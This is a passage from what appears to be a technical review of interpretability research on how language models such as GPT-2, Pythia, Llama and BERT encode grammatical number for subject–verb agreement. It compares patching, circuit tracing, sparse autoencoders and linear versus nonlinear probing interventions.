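$$f = (\ell_{\text{are}} + \ell_{\text{were}}) - (\ell_{\text{is}} + \ell_{\text{was}}),$$

where $\ell_v$ is the score that the model gives the word $v$ before the softmax. The gradient of $f$ at the last token's hidden state is the direction in which a small change raises the plural forms fastest relative to the singular ones. However, a direction can have a large gradient and still play no role, if the hidden states never vary along it. The method therefore combines the gradients with the variation between states.

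Let the rows of $H$ be the hidden states minus their mean, and let the rows of $J$ be the gradients. The matrix $HJ^\top$ contains the dot product of every state with every gradient. A singular value decomposition gives the pattern $u$ across sentences that accounts for most of this matrix, and the axis is $H^\top u$, scaled to length one.

If all sentences had the same gradient $w$, the axis would be proportional to $H^\top H w$, which is the covariance matrix times $w$. A least-squares probe does the reverse. In the earlier example of a misleading probe, the component that encodes number had a weight of 0.2 and the useless one a weight of 10. Multiplying by the variances turns these into 0.8 and 0.001, so the axis points almost entirely along the component that encodes number. In general, if $w$ comes from least squares on balanced classes, the two operations cancel and leave exactly the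 difference in means. In the six models the study tested, the axis and the difference in means were close, with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

The study used 1,200 sentence beginnings, half to find the axis and half to test it. All contain an attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets" or "The key that guards the cabinets", and some are deliberately ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes". The study extracted an axis at every layer and kept the layer where reflection had the greatest effect, so the choice of layer depended partly on interventions.

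The table shows how well each model distinguished plural from singular beginnings when it kept only the axis, lost it, or had its state reflected across it. The score is the share of plural–singular pairs in which the model favours plural verbs more after the plural beginning than after the singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Axis only | Axis removed | Reflected |
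|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

After "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

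After the axis was removed, the models mostly preferred the wrong verb, when they should have performed at chance. The attractors probably explain this. Their number is always the opposite of the subject's, so if the rest of the hidden state still encodes the attractor's number, it will favour the wrong verb once the subject's number is gone. This would also explain why all six models did better with the axis alone than with their full hidden states.

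The effective layers are all close to the output, which limits what the result shows about the rest of the network. GPT-2 Large's axis comes from the state right before the unembedding matrix, where a direction that controls agreement exists by construction. In the other models, at most four layers remain before the output, so the gradients for different sentences should be nearly parallel, and a single dominant axis is unsurprising. The extracted axis is still more than the unembedding direction. Keeping only one or the other preserved agreement, but removing the unembedding direction did not destroy it, whereas removing the extracted axis did.

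In a further test, the models generate text freely. At each word where a form of "be" is likely, the procedure makes a small trial change along the axis, then scales the reflection just enough to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal", and Llama 3.1 wrote "artificial intelligence have". The procedure is partly responsible for the errors with "is", since it adjusts its strength until they occur. The error with "have" is more informative, because the margin that defined the axis contains only forms of "be".

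The six models also order the same sentences similarly along their axes, from more strongly singular to more strongly plural. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and 0.62 to 0.94 across model families, and they stayed positive after the study controlled for whether each noun was singular or plural. These correlations do not show that one model's axis would work in another, since most of the models' hidden states differ in size.

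### Directions that carry over to other languages

A DAS direction that reflects only an accident of its English training sentences should be of little use in Italian. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained one-dimensional DAS in one language, at every layer and position, and applied the same directions in others. To transfer, a direction trained on "The man/men near the cabinet → is/are" would have to switch the Italian verb between "è" and "sono" after "L'uomo/Gli uomini vicino alla tavola". The study covers 15 languages and three constructions, though not every language has number agreement.

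Number directions transferred to other languages in all four models, and did so significantly better than they transferred to two controls. The first control tested whether the English direction could switch between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Unlike Arora and colleagues' control, it involved no retraining, so it tested the direction itself rather than the flexibility of DAS. The second control applied number directions to gender agreement, as in "James/Mary lied because he/she", and to the missing object in questions such as "I know what she saw". The number directions had less effect on these constructions than on number agreement in other languages, so they don't simply control grammar in general.

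Boguraev and colleagues also found that swapping worked best at the subject in the early layers, at the words in between in the middle layers, and at the last position before the verb in the late layers. The subject's number therefore seems to move through the sentence in steps, as the negation did in Pythia-1B. Hao and Linzen's results for BERT had suggested something similar.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax at all three positions tested, and this relationship was stronger in larger models at two of them. Belonging to the same language family helped less consistently. It improved transfer in all four models at the preposition, but in only two at the subject and one at the second noun.

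The templates are word-for-word translations of each other, so a direction might encode something about "man" and "uomo" instead of number in general. To check, the researchers tried different verbs after the same sentence beginnings, and the directions still transferred in most cases. The directions are therefore unlikely to depend on "is" and "are", but the test gives less evidence about the nouns, which stayed the same. Studdiford and Misra's stricter splits, which hold out subjects as well as verbs, would be a better test.

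These results also do not show that a number direction transfers between types of agreement sentence. All the number templates have a prepositional phrase after the subject, so the directions might encode the number of the first noun rather than the number of the subject, as in CausalGym.

Boguraev and colleagues describe their findings as shared mechanisms. A direction that works in two languages shows that the model encodes grammatical number similarly in both at that position, but the model could still use different attention heads in English and Italian to move that information there.

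## What tracing of heads and neurons shows about the mechanism

Boguraev and colleagues showed at which words a number direction works, but not which attention heads carry grammatical number to those words or which neurons turn it into a verb form. To find these parts, researchers change the output of individual heads and neurons and check how this affects the verb.

### Patching one part at a time

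*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic technique, activation patching, as three runs of a model. In the first run, the model reads "The key to the cabinets", and the experimenter stores the output of every attention head and every neuron (one entry of the vector inside an MLP). In the second, it reads "The keys to the cabinets". In the third, it reads the first phrase again, but the experimenter overwrites one part, such as one head's output at "cabinets", with its value from the second run. The phrases differ only in the subject, so if the model is now more likely to predict "are", that head's output must carry information about the subject's number.

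Yao and colleagues turned this into two percentages. Let $G$ be the log odds of the base sentence's verb form over the source's, averaged over many pairs. Without any patching, $G$ is $G_b$ on the base sentences and $G_s$ on the source sentences. For any part of the model,

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_b - G_s}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{mean}}}{G_b},$$

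where $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the result of giving the part its value from the source sentence, and $G_{\text{mean}}$ the result of giving it its average value over many sentences. In Pythia-1b, $G_b$ is 3.48 and $G_s$ is −3.48. Swapping the output of a single head lowers the gap to −1.25, so that head's sufficiency is 4.73/6.96, or 68 per cent. Replacing its output with the average leaves a gap of 1.15, a necessity of 67 per cent.

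These swaps are interchange interventions, like those in DAS, but the experimenter doesn't train an alignment map. A hidden state has no natural axes because, as Solinsky and Pakhomov point out, one can rewrite a network's vectors in new coordinates and adjust the matrices on either side without changing the outputs, as long as no nonlinear function comes in between. But in an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons would change what the network computes. The architecture also fixes the boundaries between heads. An effect from patching a head or neuron therefore can't come from a flexible map. The experimenter still has to choose the replacement value, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that zeros, averages and values from another sentence can lead to different conclusions.

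Circuit discovery applies patching to the whole network. It treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever a later component takes as input what an earlier one added to the residual stream. ACDC, an automatic method, cuts the edges one by one by replacing the value passed along each edge with its value from the other sentence. If the preference for "is" after "The key to the cabinets" barely changes, the edge stays cut. The remaining edges form the circuit. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found that gradients missed some number features that had strong effects when the features were changed fully.

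### Two curves in GPT-2, one in XLNet

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) patched single neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. For each construction, they took 300 sentence beginnings, such as "The mother behind the cars", and switched the subject between singular and plural. Each neuron's score was the relative change in the odds of the wrong verb form. If "approve" was a tenth as likely as "approves" before patching and an eighth as likely afterwards, the score was 0.25. They then averaged the scores of the top 5 per cent of neurons in each layer.

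In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these averages followed two curves. When the verb came right after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the effect kept growing towards the higher layers. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, as in "The kids gently admire", the effect peaked at the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet had similar curves for all constructions, which they interpret as a single mechanism. XLNet is trained on the words of a sentence in many different orders, and they suspect this keeps it from developing a special mechanism for adjacent words.

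Curves like these are indirect evidence about mechanisms. Each point is an average of ratios, so a few sentences with extreme odds can dominate it. The same neurons could also produce both curves if they mattered to different degrees.

Finlayson and colleagues also checked which neurons the constructions had in common. In GPT-2 Medium, constructions with similar syntax shared more of their top neurons, but this result is from layer 21 of 24, which they chose to show because it best fitted their expectations. In XLNet, the constructions shared fewer neurons than in the other two models. This fits poorly with the suggestion that XLNet uses a single mechanism for every construction, since the constructions should then share many neurons. Finlayson and colleagues patched GPT-2's attention heads too but got no consistent results, so they could not say how information about grammatical number gets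 from the subject to the verb when other words separate them.

### The head that carries number in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues found such heads by patching every head at the last token before the verb, using 400 pairs like "The guard/guards near the doctors". They repeated this at several points in Pythia-1b's training. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency, as a percentage.

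| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | under 2 |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The model chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0 per cent of test pairs by step 2,000 and in 94.8 per cent at the end of training. The main route from subject to verb therefore changed long after the model had learned the task. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m.

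Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last. Within each Pythia layer, attention and the MLP work in parallel, so no MLP can process what a head in layer 15 adds. That head's output passes only through a normalisation step and the unembedding matrix. So early in training, these heads must supply the grammatical number in a form that directly favours "is" or "are". Once the head in layer 13 takes over, the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 can process the number before it reaches the unembedding matrix.

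The model also came to rely on fewer neurons. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject with a gradient method and counted how many they needed for 50 per cent necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, the count fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and ended at 31. In eight of the Pythia-410m runs, it fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training, and their counts rose again at the same time.

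### Eighteen neurons

In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to the layer-13 head and 18 neurons. Ten of these neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They are active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and non-nouns. One in layer 5, for example, averages 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on non-nouns.

The other eight are at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. One is active after plural subjects and raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have", while another is active after singular subjects and raises "is", "was" and "has". Five of the eight work against agreement, and replacing their outputs with averages widens the gap between the correct and incorrect verb by 25 per cent.

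The whole circuit has a necessity of 78 per cent and a sufficiency of 83 per cent. Using all the MLP neurons in the same places, which is about 6,000 times as many neurons, raises these figures only to 83 and 88 per cent. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP because replacing its output with its average made the model's predictions worse in general. They think this MLP may construct the number feature.

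They built the circuit partly by hand and found some candidate neurons by looking for ones that write along DAS directions, so the overall search was not fully independent of DAS. But in the final test they patched the neurons themselves, and all 18 are in the top 35 of the gradient ranking, which doesn't use DAS.

DAS was also useful inside the head, whose output at each token has 256 dimensions. Swapping a single trained direction had a sufficiency of 71 per cent, slightly more than swapping the head's whole output, and swapping the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. The linear map therefore agrees with the tracing that this head is relevant, and also shows that grammatical number occupies very little of its output.

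The circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to find it, with a sufficiency of 82 per cent on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. In another test, the subject was not the first noun, as in "At the office, the guard near the doctors". Patching the circuit with "guard" and "guards" still controlled the verb, with a sufficiency of 85 per cent, so the circuit does not simply track the first noun. They did not test verbs inside a relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love", which would be a harder test.

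### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what a circuit of neurons represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector $h$ as a much longer list of features $z$, of which only a few dozen may differ from zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from them. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z,$$

where TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero, and training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each feature adds a fixed direction to $\hat{h}$, so the rebuilding is linear, but the choice of active features is not.

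Yao and colleagues report that *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs to find agreement circuits with fewer than 250 nodes in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They also cite Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who later found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be equally sparse. A small SAE circuit is therefore not proof that the SAE's features are the model's own units. The circuit's size also depends partly on the SAE. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs of features in Pythia-70m that behaved almost identically, and they suspect that their SAEs had split single features in two.

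Setting a feature's value and checking the resulting verb can also mislead. In sentences like "The man that the dog sees", one feature reliably produced plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it at the last token. But when they did not intervene, the feature depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, and the model did not use it to make the main verb agree with "man". They therefore also required a feature to differ between singular and plural subjects in ordinary runs.

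### No hop, one hop or two

The features that passed these checks formed different routes in different constructions. If the verb comes right after its subject, as it would after "The man that the dog", the subject's number is already at the last token, so no attention head needs to move it. This may fully explain the separate mechanism that Finlayson and colleagues found for adjacent subjects and verbs.

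When other words come between the subject and the verb, Pythia-70m has two routes for moving number information to the last token. In one, a head copies it directly from the subject. In the other, it goes first to the word after the subject, such as "that", and then to the last token. Solinsky and Pakhomov found no route with more than two hops. Pythia-1b may combine the two routes, because its layer-13 head gets number information from both the subject and the preposition, although the preposition contributes only about half as much.

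The two-hop route also helps explain agreement attraction. When the main subject is plural, Pythia-70m copies a feature that promotes plural verbs to every word of a following relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, to agree with "mother", but the plural feature from "boys" is active there too. Removing this feature from the last token eliminated much of the interference. "The boy that the mothers" causes less interference because the two-hop route promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones. The eleven transformers that von der Malsburg and Padó tested showed the same asymmetry in object relative clauses.

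### Is plural the marked form?

Solinsky and Pakhomov base their privative account, in which only the plural is marked, on two kinds of evidence. The first comes from removing a plural feature from plural subjects or adding it to singular ones. The table shows how far this moved the verb preference towards that of the opposite sentence, with 1 meaning a complete shift. The results are for the strongest feature in each model's embeddings, on sentences like "The man that the dog sees".

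| Model | Removed from plural subject | Added to singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the feature had a much larger effect than adding it, but in Llama adding it had the larger effect. The second kind of evidence is more consistent. In the embeddings of all three models, the features that affected agreement were all active on plural nouns, except for one singular feature in Llama. The ten subject neurons that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b without an SAE are also all plural detectors.

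At the verb, some units are active for the singular. Some of Pythia-1b's neurons at the last token are active only after singular subjects. In Pythia-70m, a feature that favours singular verbs is active by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. GPT-2 Medium may instead default to plural verbs, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, since it preferred the correct form more strongly after plural subjects in every construction. But they tested verbs like "admire", so word frequency could again be the explanation.

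### Different circuits for the same work

Two agreement circuits with different parts may still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this mainly on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". They ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models under each of five conditions (four word-frequency bands and a mix), which produced 75 circuits.

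The circuits for different bands had different edges, but only 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that appeared in just one condition appeared in all three runs. Adding these edges to those common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99 per cent of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The researchers conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that do the same work.

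A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern in all five models. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but each worked on the other's sentences, and the edges shared by most frequency bands recovered nearly all of the accuracy. These tests did not separate token positions or features within a head, so the circuits could still differ at that level.

This weakens any argument for separate mechanisms that relies only on different lists of parts, including the argument from neuron overlap in GPT-2. A better test is to move a circuit's values between constructions, as Yao and colleagues did in Pythia-1b. Values from sentences with relative clauses, patched into sentences with prepositional phrases, had a sufficiency of 95 to 97 per cent. Values from sentences like "The guard", where the verb comes next, had a sufficiency of only 59 per cent. Patching in the opposite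 direction, into "The guard", gave 85 to 93 per cent. Adjacent subjects therefore seem to be a partly separate case, as Finlayson and colleagues thought, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses use largely the same circuit.

### What a map of one hidden state leaves out

The transport of number in Pythia-1b looks close to linear, since one direction in one head carries most of it. But the head first has to select the subject. Leaving out normalisation, scaling and the encoding of word order, the output of a head at token $j$ is

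$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le j} e^{s_{kj}}}\, W_V h_i, \qquad s_{ij} = (W_Q h_j) \cdot (W_K h_i).$$

If the attention weights on $W_V h_i$ were fixed, a linear map would carry grammatical number from "key" to "cabinets". But each weight depends on a score that multiplies two hidden states, and the softmax normalizes that score against the scores of all the other tokens. No linear map of the state at "key" or of the state at "cabinets" can describe how the head weights the tokens. A direction at "cabinets" can contain only the result of this weighting, so the bracket-sequence study had to block the attention link itself to show that its agreement model relied on that link.

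How heads recognise the subject is still unclear. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on queries and keys and looked for a feature that marks subjects. They removed each feature in turn from the query of one important head, and 11.0 per cent of these removals cut the effect of the subject's number by more than half. They abandoned the search because 11.6 per cent of removals along random directions did the same.

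The MLPs are the other part that a linear map leaves out. A neuron computes $g(w \cdot h + b)$, where $g$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. Suppose $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 for one plural noun, 1 for another, −1 for a singular noun and −4 for a preposition. The neuron's outputs are then about 3, 0.8, −0.2 and 0. The difference between the two plural nouns stays at about 2, while the difference between the singular noun and the preposition shrinks from 3 to about 0.2. No linear function of $w \cdot h + b$ can do this. With only two inputs, one singular and one plural, a straight line always fits. Swaps between matched pairs can therefore succeed along one direction before the MLP and another after it without revealing what the MLP does.

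The last step, from number to verb form, also seems to depend on more than number. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency fell from 83 to 42 per cent, although the full model still strongly favoured the correct verb. They suggest that the neurons at the last token may work only when that token ends a noun phrase.

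## Direct comparisons of linear and nonlinear methods

Hao and Linzen used a linear flip to reverse the verb number BERT predicted, but did not compare it with a nonlinear method. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear interventions on BERT, using the same sentences for both. The sentences came from Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia data, with the verb hidden. Before any intervention, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 98.6 per cent of the test sentences.

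Each intervention had to change the subject's number and nothing else. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the hidden state at the missing verb should change to encode a plural subject while still encoding that "keys" is plural. Canby and colleagues checked only one other property, the number of a noun like "keys" that stands right before the verb in a prepositional phrase. This is a demanding test because the same vector has to encode the number of both nouns. But only about 17 per cent of the sentences contain such a noun, so the scores for side effects come from those sentences alone.

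### Completeness, side-effect selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues measured how an intervention changed the hidden state by training a probe for each property and comparing its output before and after the intervention. They trained these validation probes on 40 per cent of the sentences, used another 40 per cent to train the probes used in the interventions, and kept the last 20 per cent for testing.

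Completeness measures how fully the target property changed. If $\hat{p}$ is the validation probe's distribution over singular and plural after the intervention, and $p^*$ is the distribution that a perfect intervention would give, the completeness of a flip is

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{p}, p^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For a flip to plural, $p^*$ gives plural a probability of 1, so $C$ is simply the probability that the probe gives to plural. An eraser should leave the probe undecided, so $p^*$ is 50/50. The distance can then be at most 0.5, and the score becomes $1 - 2\delta$.

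Side-effect selectivity measures how little the other property changed. With $q$ and $\hat{q}$ for the second probe's distribution before and after the intervention,

$$S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{q}, q)}{\max(q)}.$$

The larger of the two original probabilities, $\max(q)$, is the furthest the distribution could have moved. (Hewitt and Liang's control-task selectivity, which compares a real task with a random one, is a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores after averaging each over the test sentences,

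$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Suppose an experimenter flips the subject of "The boy with the keys" to plural, and the first probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe gave "keys" a 0.95 probability of being plural before the flip and 0.65 afterwards. The distance is 0.30, so side-effect selectivity is 1 − 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.68, and reliability is about 0.78. An intervention that did nothing would have a perfect selectivity of 1, but its completeness and reliability would both be close to 0.

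### Attacking a nonlinear probe

The comparison included three linear methods. INLP and RLACE are erasers, and AlterRep flips states along the directions that INLP finds. The three nonlinear methods all flip states using the gradient of a multilayer probe. They come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

The simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes the hidden state in one step:

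$$h' = h - \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(h, z')\big).$$

Here $z'$ is the desired label, such as plural, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's surprisal at that label. The gradient shows whether raising each entry of the state would raise or lower the surprisal, and the method moves every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps, recalculates the gradient each time, and brings any entry that has moved by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. AutoAttack combines several attacks of this type.

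With a multilayer probe, the vector that FGSM adds depends on the state, whereas a linear probe's gradient would have the same signs everywhere, so every singular state would get the same vector. In the earlier example, singular nouns lie in a clump with plural nouns in a ring around it, and the probe reads $h_1^2 + h_2^2$. To make the state (0.3, 0.1) plural, FGSM adds $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$. To make (−0.3, 0.1) plural, it adds $(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$. Both states move outwards, but a small step in one fixed direction would move some singular states inwards.

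### Results at the last layer

Each method has a setting that controls its strength, such as $\epsilon$ or the number of directions to erase. Stronger settings generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The table gives each method's scores at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Side-effect selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
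| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The linear flip was by far the most reliable method. It also reversed nearly all of BERT's verbs at most settings, while the gradient-based methods did so only when $\epsilon$ was larger than the value at which they were most reliable. Canby and colleagues think that when a linear method is enough, a more flexible one will tend to damage other properties.

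The probe's flexibility may not be the only cause of the damage. FGSM moves all 768 entries of the state by the same amount, whereas AlterRep moves the state only along INLP's directions. Running FGSM against a linear probe would have separated the two effects, but Canby and colleagues used only multilayer probes for their gradient-based methods.

INLP's completeness of 0.33 is surprising next to AlterRep's 1.00, because both methods use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suspect a problem with erasure itself. A flipped state has a natural counterpart, the state for "The boys with the keys", but no English sentence has a subject without a number. The validation probe was therefore not trained on anything like an erased state, and its output for one may be uninformative.

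Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that an eraser has to leave the state exactly on the probe's boundary, while a flip can land anywhere well beyond it. Suppose the input to the probe's sigmoid is 6, which gives plural a probability of 0.998, and the directions that INLP found account for 4.8 of this. Erasing them leaves 1.2, a probability of 0.77, so completeness is only 0.46. Reversing them gives −3.6, which raises the probability of singular to 0.97.

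### Earlier layers

All three nonlinear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD at layer 4 had the highest reliability of any method at any layer, and the two erasers were the least reliable at nearly every layer. No method was reliable throughout the network.

Canby and colleagues take this as a sign that number may be encoded nonlinearly in early and middle layers and more linearly in later ones. They warn that evidence for the linear representation hypothesis from the last layer may not apply to earlier layers, though they don't claim to have refuted the hypothesis.

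However, they checked BERT's verb predictions only after interventions at the last layer. For every earlier layer, the only evidence is the validation probes' output. All the interventions were at the hidden verb, where Lasri and colleagues had found that erasing number had little effect up to layer 8 but did serious harm in layers 10 to 12. The nonlinear methods therefore did better mainly where BERT made little use of number at that position, and the linear method did better where BERT depended on it.

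This comparison is inconclusive because Lasri and colleagues erased number linearly, and BERT might have used nonlinearly encoded number information that survived the erasure. Flipping number nonlinearly at layer 4 and then checking the verb would test this directly. Linear methods can work in early layers, though, since Hao and Linzen reversed the number of most verbs by flipping number at the subject noun there, at least in sentences without redundant cues.

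### Using one probe to judge another

Most of these results depend on whether one probe is a fair test of an intervention built from another. An adversarial change can make an image classifier mistake one object for another although a person sees no difference. An attack on a number probe might likewise exploit the probe's weaknesses without changing the number information that BERT uses. A separate validation probe doesn't rule this out, because such attacks often work on other classifiers trained for the same task. The risk seems particularly high when both probes are multilayer networks trained on the same kind of hidden state.

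Canby and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with linear validation probes. The order of the methods at each layer stayed the same, and the gradient-based methods' scores at the last layer were very similar, so their results don't depend on both probes being multilayer networks. The linear methods' scores did change. AlterRep's selectivity fell, which reduced its lead in the later layers, and the erasers scored higher on completeness but lower on selectivity. A multilayer probe can use nonlinear information that a linear intervention leaves in place, so it detects less change in both properties.

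Correlations in the text could also have biased the comparison. In the test set, a plural noun right before the verb is about twice as common after plural subjects as after singular ones, so a probe for the subject's number could learn to rely partly on that noun's number. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data but left it in the intervention probes' data, because researchers often can't control for such correlations. Some of the side effects may therefore come from intervention probes that had partly learned the wrong noun's number.

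None of these precautions addresses the problem that Emneby and colleagues found, in which a probe accurately reads a property from a component that has no influence on the output. A validation probe that relies on such a component will register a successful flip even though the verb stays the same. Checking the verb directly guards against this, and AlterRep at the last layer passed that check as well.

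### HDMI and the model's own scores

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, avoid the first probe altogether. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), takes the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms before the softmax,

$$M(h) = \ell_{\text{are}}(h) - \ell_{\text{is}}(h),$$

and repeatedly moves the hidden state along its gradient,

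$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \nabla_h M(h).$$

Subtracting the score for "is" matters because a change that raises the score for "are" can raise the score for "is" even more. When Khorasani and colleagues left out this subtraction, completeness on Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.74 in Llama 3 8B, while selectivity barely changed.

HDMI follows gradients, but it is a linear method at the last layer, where Khorasani and colleagues intervene by default. There the margin is $h \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$ plus a constant, so its gradient is the same vector for every sentence. With their settings, a step size of 1 and 30 steps, HDMI adds $30\,(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$ to $h$. Enough steps are guaranteed to reverse the verb, whatever the model has learned about agreement. In a middle layer, the method would be nonlinear because the gradient would depend on the later attention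 heads and MLPs.

Khorasani and colleagues don't report the resulting verbs. They use Canby and colleagues' scores, again with separate validation probes and with the nearby noun's number as the property to preserve. Their baselines are AlterRep, FGSM and PGD. These are the results on the Wikipedia sentences:

| Method | Llama 3 8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia-70m: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
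|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

(The appendix gives PGD's reliability in Pythia-70m as 0.47 instead, with exactly the same three scores as in Llama.)

HDMI's completeness is more informative than a reversed verb would be. The vector comes only from a pair of verb forms, yet adding it made a probe trained on other sentences predict the opposite number for the subject. The directions that separate verb forms at the output must therefore overlap with the direction the probe uses, across the many different verbs in natural text.

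The comparison with the nonlinear methods is less convincing. HDMI is given the two verb forms for every sentence, whereas the other methods rely on a general probe for number. Khorasani and colleagues also list only three values of $\epsilon$ for the gradient-based baselines (0.5, 1 and 10), while Canby and colleagues tried 29 values from 0.005 to 5 and found that 0.112 worked best in BERT. The best value differs between models, but such a coarse search could easily miss it. PGD takes at least 40 steps to change its own probe's prediction, so its low completeness in Llama suggests that the change often did not transfer to the validation probe.

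Khorasani and colleagues also ran the four methods on CausalGym, the benchmark from Arora and colleagues. On agreement across a prepositional phrase, HDMI's reliability was 0.97 in both Llama and Pythia. Among the baselines, AlterRep scored 0.91 in Llama and 0.51 in Pythia, FGSM scored 0.91 and 0.66, and PGD scored 0.36 and 0.92. In some Pythia tasks, the intervention probes were only about 70 per cent accurate, which made the baselines unstable until Khorasani and colleagues trained the probes on more data.

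On agreement across an object relative clause, every method in both models had a selectivity of exactly 1, probably because of the property chosen to be preserved. For CausalGym, Khorasani and colleagues used the type of the most recent preposition, with "none" as one of the options. "The guard that the customers hated" has no preposition, so the label is "none" for every sentence of this kind and the probe has no other label to predict. Even in sentences with a prepositional phrase, the score measures whether the state still encodes a word like "with", not whether it still encodes the attractor's number, which a flip seems more likely to damage.

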